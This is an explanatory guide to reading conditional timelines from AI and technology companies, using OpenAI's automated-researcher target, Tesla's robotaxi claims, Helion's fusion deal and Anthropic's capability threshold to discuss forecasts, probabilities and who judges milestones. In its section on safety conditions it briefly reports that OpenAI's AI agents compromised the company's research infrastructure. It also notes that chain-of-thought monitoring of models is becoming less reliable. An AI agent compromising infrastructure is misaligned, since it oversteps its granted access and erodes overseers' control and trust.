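# How to read AI company timelines that depend on breakthroughs not yet made

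## What a conditional timeline is and how to read its parts

AI companies often publish dates for systems that they cannot yet build. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. On Tesla's earnings call on 28 January 2026, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that, "pending regulatory approval", the company expected to have fully autonomous vehicles in a quarter to half of the United States by the end of the year.

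Both are conditional timelines, meaning dated statements about a future system that hold only if something not yet achieved happens. OpenAI's depended on a capability nobody had shown, an AI system that could carry out larger research projects on its own. Musk named a permit as his condition, though Tesla's software presumably also needed more work, since the company had only just begun giving paid rides in Austin with no safety monitor in the car. People tend to repeat only the year, which is the least informative part of such statements.

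### The six parts

It helps to list the parts of a conditional timeline separately and note any that the speaker left out. The milestone is the event the speaker gives a date for. The enabling condition is whatever must happen first, and the definition states what would count as success. The last two parts are the speaker's stated confidence and who decides whether the milestone has been reached. Forecasters call that decision resolution.

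| Part | OpenAI, October 2025 | Tesla, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | A "true automated AI researcher" | Fully autonomous vehicles in a quarter to half of the US |
| Date | March 2028 | End of 2026 |
| Enabling condition | A research capability that nobody had shown | Approval from regulators |
| Definition | A system that delivers larger research projects autonomously | No unit for "a quarter" |
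| Stated confidence | "We may totally fail" | "Probably, I don't know" |
| Who resolves it | Nobody named | Nobody named |

Loose definitions make these timelines much harder to read. OpenAI described its planned AI researcher as a "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. That description doesn't specify how large the projects are or how much people can help. By September 2026, Fortune (2026) was describing a system that could set its own research questions, which is harder than finishing a project someone else chose. In TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman answers a question about AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most mental work) by calling the term "hugely overloaded" and offering the researcher as a goal that OpenAI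 could define instead.

Musk did not say whether his "quarter" referred to land, people or states. Texas has about 7% of the country's land and 9% of its people, and it is one state in fifty, so the choice of unit changes the result. Musk also said something easier to check, that Tesla expected to be in "dozens of major cities" by the end of the year even if it had to win permission city by city. On 3 December 2026 its robotaxi service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), a Chinese report on that day's shareholder meeting.

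A careful definition can also lose precision as other people repeat it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60%+ chance that AI research with no human involved would happen by the end of 2028. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, defined this as a system powerful enough that it "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Within days, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported it as a 60%+ chance of a model "fully training its successor", which changed a forecast about an ability into one about an event. If a lab had the ability by then but chose not to use it, Clark would be right and the forecast Axios printed would be wrong.

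A stated confidence level applies only to the milestone it was given for. At the December meeting, Musk claimed to be 99% confident that Tesla's unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year". Ehsan (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* that this was Musk's personal forecast, separate from company guidance and from any regulator's approval. The 99% therefore covers whether the software will work, but not whether anyone may legally ride in the car.

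Tentative wording doesn't prove that a date is unreliable, either. OpenAI had also set a nearer goal, an automated research "intern" by September 2026, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* recalls that Altman had called it only "plausible". That month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements", so the company that set the target also judged whether it had been met.

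### Forecast, target, plan, commitment, scenario

A forecast, such as Clark's, is an estimate of how likely an event is to happen by a given date. A target is a date a company works toward, which may not be the date it thinks most likely. Altman wrote of the March 2028 goal that "we may totally fail", in a post quoted by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

A plan is a sequence of steps with people and money assigned to them. On the January call, Musk described Tesla's plan to stop making its Model S and Model X cars in the following quarter and convert their space in the Fremont factory to build Optimus, its humanoid robot. A scenario is a description of what would follow if something happened, and it need not include an estimate of how likely that is. On the same call, Musk imagined owners lending their cars to a driverless fleet and earning more than the lease costs, so that "you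 basically get paid to own a Tesla".

A binding commitment penalizes a company for failing to deliver. For example, Helion, a US company trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, agreed in May 2023 to supply Microsoft from its first power plant. Helion (2023) expected the plant to be online by 2028, with a target of at least 50 megawatts after a year of ramping up. Its chief executive, David Kirtley, called the deal "a binding agreement that has financial penalties". New Atlas, which reported the remark, added that outsiders would need to see the terms to know how excited to get. That seems right, since even a legally binding commitment would mean little in practice if the penalty were small.

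The year 2028 appears in Clark's forecast, OpenAI's target and Helion's contract. If the year ended with none of the three met, Clark would not exactly have been wrong, because someone who gives 60% expects to miss four times in ten, and only a run of such forecasts could expose a bias. OpenAI would have missed a goal that its chief executive had said it might miss, which would reveal little about what the company believed. Helion would face penalties. If 2028 had been the final date in a plan, a reader could find the step that overran. If it had been the setting of a scenario, nobody would have been wrong, because a scenario is not a prediction.

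Journalists and public bodies often blur these categories. Altman called March 2028 a goal, but TechCrunch's headline presented it as something OpenAI "will have", and a writer at The Information called it a "very specific prediction". Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came closer to a forecast in June 2026. In *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), they gave their "internal belief" that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff. This milestone is smaller than the original goal, and "may" is compatible with almost any probability.

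Tesla's *Form 10-K* (2025), the annual report it files with US securities regulators, lists "expects", "plans" and even "will" among the words that mark a forward-looking statement. Such statements "are not guarantees", and Tesla accepts no obligation to update them, so investors may not be told when an expected date changes.

### Capability and deployment, breakthrough and engineering

A capability can exist inside a company well before anyone outside can use it, because deployment, the release of a system to its intended users, needs separate permission. dpa-AFX's *Musk* (2026), a German agency report on the December remark, gives the end of 2027 as the date by which Tesla's cars will be *able* to drive themselves worldwide. Before the cars can carry paying passengers, Tesla must also meet each country's rules, and, as Ehsan notes, liability for driverless crashes is still an open question.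 Tesla already faces such limits in the EU, where nine countries had approved its Full Self-Driving software by the third quarter of 2026, but only in a form that requires a supervising driver.

OpenAI's automated researcher is unusual because its first user would be OpenAI. The company could reach its milestone without anyone outside using the system, and it says that people there still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". A public release by March 2028 would be a different event from the one Altman announced.

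Here, a breakthrough means a capability that nobody has yet shown and that nobody can schedule as ordinary engineering. Tesla's driving software depends on breakthroughs in a way that its factory does not. Tesla has built production lines before, so its managers can list the machines, suppliers and permits that a new line needs and estimate a time for each. Factory dates still slip, but somebody can usually name the missing part. Musk warned in January that Optimus had a completely new supply chain, and that if 10,000 things need to go right, one slow part holds up the rest. By December Tesla had started Optimus production on the Fremont line, 刘 reported, while Musk put production at scale around the last quarter of 2027.

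Nobody can list all the problems left to solve in unsupervised driving, because engineers find out which rare situations defeat the software when cars meet them. With a half-built factory, the last two years of work are a fairly good guide to the next two. They are a much weaker guide with an unsolved problem, so a date for solving it is closer to a guess about how much work remains.

Many projects mix the two, and readers may mistake news about the part a company can schedule for news about the whole. Helion (2025) announced in July 2025 that it had begun work on the site of its plant in Washington state and that it "remains on track" for 2028. Site work is progress on the building, but it is weak evidence about whether the machine inside will produce power. NEI Magazine reported that when Helion signed the deal, Andrew Holland of the Fusion Industry Association called 2028 "aggressive"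 and said that no one had yet delivered electricity from fusion, though he also credited the company with a strong plan. Helion also still needed approvals from the US nuclear regulator, so its date depended on a breakthrough, a construction schedule and a permit.

### Probabilities attached to dates

Along with the 60%, Clark gave a probability of 30% by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. If that means the end of 2027, the two figures are enough to show how probabilities like these work.

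A *probability by a date* covers every moment up to that date, so it can't fall as the date moves later. If we treat Clark's "60%+" by the end of 2028 as exactly 60%, subtracting his 30% by the end of 2027 leaves 30% for 2028 itself. The remaining 40% covers all later years and the possibility that the event never happens.

A *conditional probability* is the chance of one thing given another:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

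Suppose that 2027 ends and no such system exists. The chance that one arrives in 2028 is then 0.30 / 0.70, or about 43%. The probability for the end of 2028 has dropped from 60% to 43%. This drop follows from the original forecast and requires no bad news except that no system arrived by the end of 2027. Someone who still says 60% has either learned something encouraging or failed to update.

The same formula, turned round, handles enabling conditions. The chance of driverless service in some country in 2027 is the chance that the software works there, times the chance that regulators approve it in time *given* that it works. If we take Musk's 99% at face value and assume, purely for illustration, a 50% chance of approval, the result is 0.99 × 0.5, or just under 50%, and nearly all of the doubt comes from regulatory approval, which Musk's number doesn't include.

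The *median* is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. If Clark's probability rises evenly through 2028, it passes 50% around the end of August, two thirds of the way through the year. An *early estimate* is a date with a lower probability, such as the end of 2027, to which Clark gives 30%. Two people with the same beliefs can therefore announce different years because one quotes an early estimate and the other a median. If someone's probabilities are accurate and they always announce the 30% date, that date will be too early about seven times in ten.

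### Who relies on these dates

Investors have the most money at stake in these timelines. Tesla was worth about $1.68 trillion in early December 2026, near 196 times the earnings analysts expected for 2027, and Ehsan thinks investors paying that price already expect Musk to meet his driverless timeline. If regulators take longer, shareholders lose money. An investor who wrongly dismisses the date misses the gain, which is a smaller cost than a loss.

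Governments and international bodies watch the dates as warnings. The AI incidents monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, logged the March 2028 goal within days as a possible source of future harm. OECD's *OpenAI Plans Autonomous AI Researcher by 2028* (2025) notes that no harm had yet occurred. A government that expects a system too late may not have laws or trained staff ready when it arrives. If it expects the system too early, it spends money and political attention on something that does not come, and may struggle to get its next warning taken seriously. Forecasters who err in either direction pass the error on to the many people who use their estimates.

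The two errors have very different consequences for safety planners. OpenAI writes that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace" with capabilities. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend. A safeguard is worth having when the probability that it will be needed, times the loss it would prevent, exceeds its cost. At Clark's 30% for the end of 2027, a safeguard is worth having if it would prevent a loss more than about 3.3 times its cost. On Clark's numbers, a planner who waits for the median date would have a 30% chance of being at least eight months late.

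## How companies state the conditions

A company's date for a future system can depend on a missing capability, a supply of chips, power and money, a regulator's permission, a safety result, or progress continuing as before. OpenAI is a useful example because, between October 2025 and September 2026, its executives linked nearly all of these conditions to the automated researcher, though they usually stated them apart from the date.

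### Five kinds of condition

The capability OpenAI lacked was the ability to work for a long time without help. In the livestream of 28 October 2025 that announced the goal, Pachocki measured models by how long a person would need for the tasks they can complete, and put the figure at about five hours. According to the transcript, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025), he expected that horizon to "continue to extend rapidly" but gave no figure for March 2028. A project that takes one person three months is about 500 hours of work, a hundred times as much. To reach it by the end of March 2028, the horizon would have to double about every 4.4 months. (Three months is only an illustration.)

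In the same livestream, Altman said OpenAI had committed to a little over 30 gigawatts of data centres at a total cost of about $1.4 trillion, an amount it felt "currently comfortable with" given its expected revenue and ability to raise capital. He said the company would need much more if the research succeeded and people wanted the services. He hoped eventually to build a gigawatt of capacity every week, at about $20 billion per gigawatt. The existing commitments come to around $45 billion per gigawatt. If the two figures cover the same costs, the price would have to fall by more than half. The research also depends on data centres, and investors will presumably pay for more of them only if the research goes well.

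Tesla's January 2026 statement includes the condition "pending regulatory approval". Outsiders can check this fairly easily, because a regulator either has or hasn't issued a permit. The company can also blame the regulator if it misses the date.

Companies usually judge for themselves whether they have met a safety condition. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind*, "Scaling AI systems has to be constrained by our confidence in safety". OpenAI wrote on the same day, 6 September 2026, that whether to proceed toward self-improving AI must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". Neither text includes a test for whether its conditions have been met.

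The safety condition delayed some of OpenAI's work that summer. After its AI agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August, new restrictions on the Astra family of models cut the computing power going to that family by 59% in a week. Researchers then increased the computing power going to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. A safety condition can therefore delay one model while most of the research continues, so a safety pause doesn't necessarily push back the milestone.

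Continued progress is the hardest condition to check. Pachocki wrote in his essay that "if AI development continues along its current path", the systems of the next few years would probably bring capability jumps at least as large as the recent ones. But the current path more or less consists of large capability jumps. If the jumps stopped, the condition would have failed, so no outcome could prove the forecast wrong. A speaker could make the forecast checkable by stating the condition in terms of inputs, such as how fast training compute grows, and then predicting capability from those.

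### Four logical forms

How a speaker links the condition to the date determines what could prove the statement wrong. In the table below, A is the condition, B is the milestone and T is the deadline. "Void" means the statement was neither right nor wrong, like a bet on a cancelled race.

| Form | What the speaker commits to | Wrong if | If A never happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| B by T if A | B arrives on time, given A | A happens but B misses T | Void |
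| B within k months of A | A maximum gap between A and B | k months pass after A without B | Void |
| A and B by T | Both events | Either one misses T | Wrong |
| B by T, no condition given | B, whatever it depends on | B misses T | Wrong, if B needed A |

Musk's January 2026 statement has the first form, but it is weak because it sets no deadline for the condition. Nobody would expect Tesla's cars to cover a quarter of the country by 31 December if regulators approved them on the 30th, but the wording doesn't exclude that case. A more careful speaker would say "if regulators approve by June".

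Void cases can also inflate a forecaster's score. Suppose a company makes ten statements of this form, the condition is met in four cases, and the milestone arrives on time in one of those four. Textbook logic treats an "if" sentence as true whenever its condition is false, so the company would score seven out of ten. Leaving out the void cases gives one out of four, which is the sensible score. But a reader should see the six void cases next to it, because a company whose statements mostly turn out void has told people very little.

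Helion's target of 50 megawatts after a year of ramping up has the second form. The year starts when the plant does, so if the plant opened in 2031, Helion could still meet the power target in 2032. Readers can call the project late only because Helion separately expected the plant to be online by 2028.

News reports can give the same prediction different conditions. In April 2019 Musk told investors that he felt "very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year". According to Inside Towers' *Musk Says Robotaxi is on Track but Faces Regulatory Hurdles*, he added that he was confident of "at least regulatory approval somewhere, literally next year". This prediction has the form "A and B by T", since Musk predicted the approval as well as the cars. Fortune (2019) reported that robotaxis should be on the road in 2020, "pending regulatory approval", which makes approval a condition.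 Musk may have used both versions that day. But if no regulator approved robotaxis in 2020, the prediction would be wrong as Inside Towers quotes it and void as Fortune worded it.

Musk also gave a date without conditions at the event: "Next year, for sure, we'll have over 1 million robo taxis on the road" (quoted in Business Insider's *Elon Musk admits Tesla's plan for a million-strong robotaxi network*, 2020). Such a date still depends on things going right, but the speaker has taken on all the risk that they won't, which makes this form the easiest to check.

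Heads of other AI companies have used it too. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* collects several examples from early 2025. At Davos in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was "relatively confident" that models would gradually become better than people at almost everything "over the next two or three years", so the outer limit is January 2028. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said AGI was "probably a handful of years away", which has no outer limit because "a handful" is not a specific number.

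### What hedging words tell a reader

Altman's confidence varied within the October livestream. He told viewers that OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before", then called both the intern and the researcher "plausible". Later, while explaining why OpenAI might need more data centres, he mentioned Pachocki's research coming to fruition, "which we think it will". Read literally, that means odds above 50%. "Plausible" is less specific, because someone who believed the odds were 15% could use it as honestly as someone who believed they were 70%. Altman also applied it to two milestones eighteen months apart, one much harder than the other, so readers can't tell from it which he thought more likely.

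"On track" compares progress with a schedule, so it means little unless the schedule has milestones. In the April 2026 podcast interview *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, the host asked Pachocki how he felt about the two dates. He mentioned the explosive growth of coding tools and called it "a signal that something here is on track", without saying what the "something" was. The only milestone OpenAI had published between October 2025 and March 2028 was the September 2026 intern, so outsiders had only one interim date on which to check progress.

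"Confident" is more informative if the reader checks what the speaker is confident about. Altman wrote in early 2025 that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", which is a claim about knowledge and includes no date. Amodei gave a date when he said he was "relatively confident". Musk named both a product and a date when he said he was "very confident" in 2019, and he was wrong.

Altman's warning that "we may totally fail" is fair, and including it is better than omitting it. But it only rules out certain success, so readers can't derive a probability from it.

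People disagree widely about the numbers behind such words, even when they wrote the words themselves. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, gives an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his group wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent had odds of about 65% in mind, but a State Department official took the phrase to mean something much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. In *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018), Andrew Mauboussin and Michael Mauboussin asked about 1,700 people to put numbers on common phrases, and the answers for "real possibility" also ranged from about 20% to 80%.

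When a reader turns "plausible" into 40%, the number therefore comes mostly from the reader. The example of Kent's colleagues is more worrying for company statements, because several people often draft them together and may not have a single probability in mind.

### The March 2028 target, word by word

Pachocki announced the target first. He called the dates "internal goals and goal timelines", said that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them", and said OpenAI was using them to plan. For March 2028, he said, the company was looking toward a system that could handle "larger research projects" on its own and "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher". Altman then described it as "a legitimate AI researcher". In the questions afterwards, he said that "our intention, our goal" was a "true automated AI researcher", a phrase he also used in his written post.

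Neither man included a condition in the sentence that gave the target date, but both discussed conditions elsewhere in the hour. Pachocki expected the five-hour horizon to grow through better algorithms and more computing power, including the power a model uses while working on a problem, where he saw "orders and orders of magnitude to go". Altman covered the money when he described the data centres. Some of this was blurred in later accounts. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that OpenAI aimed to run both systems on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, whereas Altman's post mentions those chips only for the intern.

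The adjectives "meaningful", "legitimate" and "true" make the goal sound demanding but add nothing an outsider could test. Pachocki's "and" could join two descriptions of one system or two different systems. Neither he nor Altman gave a success rate or said whether one impressive demonstration would be enough. Altman came close to admitting the gap when he said the goal was to have such a researcher "and define what that means", which leaves the definition still to be written. Journalists supplied their own definitions. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took the target to mean an AI that handles "entire research projects", although Pachocki had said only "larger" ones.

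OpenAI's leaders returned to the subject three times in 2026. They kept the same date but changed how they described the system and the people around it.

| When | What OpenAI or its leaders described | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A "fully automated AI researcher" | Not stated |
| April 2026 | A system that works alone for longer, on less specific tasks, than the intern | Set the task |
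| June 2026 | AI doing "a significant fraction of our research" | Work "in tandem" with it |
| September 2026 | "An automated AI researcher" | Supervise it |

The April interview is the most helpful of these because Pachocki distinguished a researcher from an intern by how long the system works mostly on its own and how specific its instructions have to be. He didn't expect systems that year that people could tell to "go solve alignment", but thought OpenAI "might get there at some point". In June, Altman and Pachocki instead set the date for automating a fraction of the research, and wrote that automating everything "would be dangerous". In September, OpenAI again set the date for the researcher, which it now described as a system that "can work under human supervision".

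The September 2026 wording is arguably a retreat from "fully automated". But a doctoral student also works under supervision, so the new wording may describe the original system with its safeguards mentioned. Suppose that in March 2028 OpenAI has a system that finishes month-long projects while a person corrects it every few days. The company could reasonably say it had met the September 2026 version, but it would be much harder to say it had met the October 2025 version. Anyone who had recorded only the date would not notice the difference.

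Safety also became an explicit condition for AI progress. In October 2025, Pachocki described safety work as preparation for very capable systems. He picked out one promising tool, monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but warned that it was "somewhat fragile". By September 2026, he was writing that OpenAI's ability to rely on this tool was "progressively diminishing", and that he expected AI progress to be increasingly limited by how far people could trust their monitoring.

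OpenAI also expects to need AIs that do research to meet the condition. Altman and Pachocki wrote in June that enough progress on alignment would require AIs to "iterate alongside us". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds a related argument of Pachocki's circular, because Pachocki would address the dangers of powerful AI by building more powerful AI. The circularity isn't necessarily a flaw, since a weaker system could help make a slightly stronger one safe. Pachocki proposes something like this when he writes of building up the safety case for more capable AIs step by step. But a condition that a company meets in steps has no single completion date, so an outsider could not say in January 2028 whether it held.

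### When the named condition isn't the real one

On 12 April 2020 a Twitter user asked Musk how long Tesla's robotaxi fleet would take. "Functionality still looking good for this year", he replied. "Regulatory approval is the big unknown" (reprinted in Carscoops, 2020). A reader would naturally conclude that the software was nearly finished and that the remaining doubt was about regulatory approval.

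The software was far from finished. Tesla's cars were at Level 2, meaning the car steers and brakes but a person must watch the road throughout. Electrek (2020) wrote that by "functionality" Musk probably meant "feature-complete", his earlier term for software that has all its intended features. Such software can still make mistakes that a driver has to catch. Five years later, as Tesla prepared its first service in Austin, Fortune (2025) still described driverless operation as "a big leap from Level 2 autonomy". Paid rides with no safety monitor in the car began only in January 2026.

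Some states allowed driverless cars. Texas had passed a law permitting them in 2017, and in October 2020 Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix, Arizona. The need for approval therefore does not explain why Tesla had no driverless cars anywhere, although it was a real obstacle to a fleet of a million cars across the country, and Musk was right that nobody could predict approval.

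Musk's earlier schedule had the conditions the other way round. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Musk plans to roll out fully self-driving Tesla next year*, he said in 2019 that the technology would arrive between April and June 2020, and he was confident of approval in a few states by the end of that year. By April 2020, approval was "the big unknown" and the technology was "looking good for this year", which extended its deadline by six months. Later that month he told investors that "punctuality is not my strong suit". In remarks reported by Teslarati, he also said that any new functionality "goes through extensive testing" before release, and 2021 was now the earliest likely year.

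Working software and regulatory approval were never independent conditions, which is partly why this kind of mistake is easy to miss. Regulators mostly approve systems that somebody can show to work, so unfinished software can look from outside like missing approval. One check is to imagine that the named condition is met tomorrow and ask whether the company could then go ahead. Tesla could not have gone ahead in April 2020, even with approval. A second check is to look at places where the condition is already met. By December 2026, Tesla's robotaxis covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, which have comparatively loose rules, but the company had expected dozens of major cities. That suggests permits were not the only thing holding it back this time either.

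Pachocki's September essay has a similar structure to Musk's tweet. He wrote that the core challenge of automating AI research "is not 'getting there'" but keeping people involved. This treats the capability as more or less on its way and safety as the uncertain part. He had better grounds than Musk, since OpenAI's agents were improving quickly and he cited internal results. But in September 2026, OpenAI's March 2028 date for an automated researcher still depended on capability as well as safety. In the previous six months, agents had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what they produced.

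### A checklist for coding a statement

Two people who code the same statement independently should get the same result, so each step needs a rule for doubtful cases.

1. Copy the sentence word for word, with the speaker and the date. If only a journalist's paraphrase exists, mark the entry "second-hand" and don't code the hedge.
2. Choose one type. A number or an "I expect" makes it a forecast, and "goal", "aim" or "intention" makes it a target. If both appear, code the one that is in the same clause as the date.
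3. Write down the milestone in the speaker's words, followed by any definition the speaker gave on the same occasion. If there was none, write "undefined" and leave it at that.
4. Turn the deadline into a day, using the last day the words allow. "By March 2028" becomes 31 March 2028, and "two or three years" means three years from the day of speaking. "A few years" or "a handful" gets "no date".
5. List as stated conditions only those that the speaker ties to the milestone with a word such as "if", "pending", "depends" or "assuming", in the same sentence or the next. Label each one capability, resources, permission, safety or continued progress. Conditions that the coder infers go in a separate column.
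6. Choose the form. If the speaker also predicts that the condition will be met by the deadline, it is "A and B by T". If the clock starts when the condition is met, it is "B within k months of A". Any other stated condition makes it "B by T if A", and no stated condition makes it a bare date.
7. Copy the hedge nearest to the date and note which claim it belongs to. Enter a probability only if the speaker gave one.
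8. Complete the sentence "This is wrong if, by [day], ...", and for the two "if" forms also "This is void if ...". If the first sentence can't be finished without inventing a definition, code the statement "cannot be scored".
9. Give every restatement its own row, even when the date hasn't changed, and never overwrite the original.

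## Who decides that a milestone has been reached

Even when a statement has been carefully coded, someone has to decide from the evidence whether the milestone was reached. OpenAI's research intern is the best case to study because the company named the month in advance, that month has passed, and OpenAI published figures with its verdict.

### From "intern-level" to a definition

In October 2025, Altman described the goal in a livestream as "an intern-level AI research assistant", according to Engadget, and in a written post as an automated research intern running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Neither description includes a task length, a success rate or a limit on human help. Real interns range from undergraduates who need help every hour to doctoral students who leave with a published paper.

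By the following spring, the description of the intern included a task length. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the intern as a system for tasks that would take a person a few days. In September 2026 OpenAI defined it as a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days.

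The task length of a few days was therefore public about six months before the deadline. That counts in OpenAI's favour, since the company couldn't know in March exactly how good its agents would be in September, though it could guess better than anyone else. "Well-defined" and "under human direction" fairly describe an intern's work, but they don't fit well with "automated". The definition no longer mentions GPUs. The word "including" loosens it most, because a system that can do only some tasks of that length still qualifies.

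### What OpenAI measured

The most widely repeated figure was 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, as of mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent's running time. Before June, total agent time was below total human time. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, calculates that the August figure equals 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, counting agents that run in parallel and the subagents they start. A researcher who runs four agents for a little over six hours reaches that total, whether or not the agents produce anything good. Kahn nevertheless reported the figure as "more than three days of research output" for each human day, treating running time as output.

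The spending figures have a similar weakness, because they don't measure how much research the agents did. Heavy use is decent evidence only that staff find the agents worth using. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day. OpenAI calculated these figures at the prices it charges outside customers, so its own costs are presumably lower. It also counted everyone in the research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

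Other figures are closer to the work itself. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown a lot. Researchers were posting fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team had stopped holding office hours. People were asking agents for help they used to get from colleagues. The drop in requests is perhaps the most persuasive indirect sign, since nobody was trying to make that number look good.

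OpenAI also tried to measure success directly by having an AI agent classify researchers' sessions. It found that success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, judged by how long a task would take a person. It left out sessions whose outcome was unclear, and it counted a task as a success even if a person had stepped in, which happened in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks over six months.

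OpenAI used a scheme developed by the research group Epoch AI to sort the agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. All the categories grew during 2026, though planning stayed tiny. Code for research and infrastructure had been the largest category in January.

### A loose grade and a strict one

On a loose reading, the milestone requires a system that, under human direction, completes some well-defined research tasks, including a few that are several days long. OpenAI very probably had such a system by September 2026. Interventions don't count against the system on this reading, because the definition allows for human direction.

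A strict reading of "automated" might require the system to finish most tasks of a few days with no help after the first instructions. OpenAI's figures don't support that even for tasks of four to eight hours. If the agents had succeeded at every one of these tasks, and a person had stepped in on more than half, the agents would have finished fewer than half on their own. With an overall success rate of 70%, the unaided share would be below 35%. Three days of work is 24 hours, three to six times as long as these tasks, and longer tasks needed more steering.

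Graded strictly, the milestone was "not shown" rather than "failed". Some researchers probably interrupted agents that would have finished anyway, and because the system was improving throughout, a six-month average understates how well it worked by the end.

OpenAI's case is better than it looks from the headline numbers alone. It published the unflattering intervention figure, called its measurements preliminary, and warned that the overall pace of research probably wouldn't keep up with these metrics. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) concedes that human interns need supervision too, but objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade, mostly on evidence about spending and volume. Jungco makes the narrower complaint that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the agent time yields 3.1 times the science.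 OpenAI never claimed that it did, so this is mainly an objection to how others read the number.

I doubt Gear Live's suggestion that watching how fast OpenAI ships better models "would settle it". Release dates also depend on computing power and on safety decisions such as that summer's training pause, so models could arrive faster even if the intern hasn't improved, or slower even if it has.

### A contract panel for AGI

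OpenAI's earlier contract with Microsoft, its largest corporate investor, let OpenAI's board decide when the company had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights covered only technology from before that point, so a great deal of money depended on the decision, and OpenAI could have cut off its most important partner by declaring success. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test, which OpenAI would pass once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. This test is easier to check than most definitions of AGI, but a company could pass it with a much narrower product, or build AGI and lose money on it.

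Under the agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced on 28 October 2025, the day of the livestream, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. It would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, whether or not the panel had verified AGI.

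OpenAI thus stood to gain if AGI was declared early and Microsoft if it was declared late, which is a good reason to let neither decide. But the panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could stop a premature claim but could do nothing if OpenAI had AGI and did not announce it. The companies' announcement also did not name the panel's members or set out a test for them to apply.

OpenAI and Microsoft amended their deal in April 2026. OpenAI's revenue-share payments now continue through 2030 regardless of its technological progress, subject to a total cap. Microsoft's licence, which runs through 2032, is no longer exclusive. The largest payment that had depended on the panel's verdict no longer does, so they have much less reason to fight over what AGI means.

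### Redefined milestones

A milestone can be redefined in different ways. OpenAI defined the intern after leaving the term undefined, while the two companies bound by the AGI clause replaced one test for AGI with another. A company can also loosen a definition it has already given, as OpenAI arguably did when it added human supervision to its description of the March 2028 researcher.

Filling in a missing definition looks the most innocent, and often it is. But a company that waits until it knows what its system can do can sincerely pick a definition that the system happens to satisfy. A definition deserves the most trust when it dates from the original announcement and the least when it first appears alongside the claim of success.

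To check whether a change in a milestone's wording matters, a reader can grade the same evidence under each version. If the verdict is the same, the change doesn't matter. If the system passes only the later version, the company has delivered part of what it announced, which is a form of slippage even if it met the date.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safety measures to capability thresholds, one of which concerns AI speeding up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that this threshold can be met in two ways. The first is to build a model that could replace the company's entire research staff, including engineers, for a comparable price. The second is for the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings what would ordinarily take two. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling,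 and the trend must look likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling.

The declaration came in the paperwork for Anthropic's planned public share sale. On 26 October 2026 the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened once. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall pace and on "what we expect from future models", not on observations of current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the announcement was about where the research is heading rather than about a single model.

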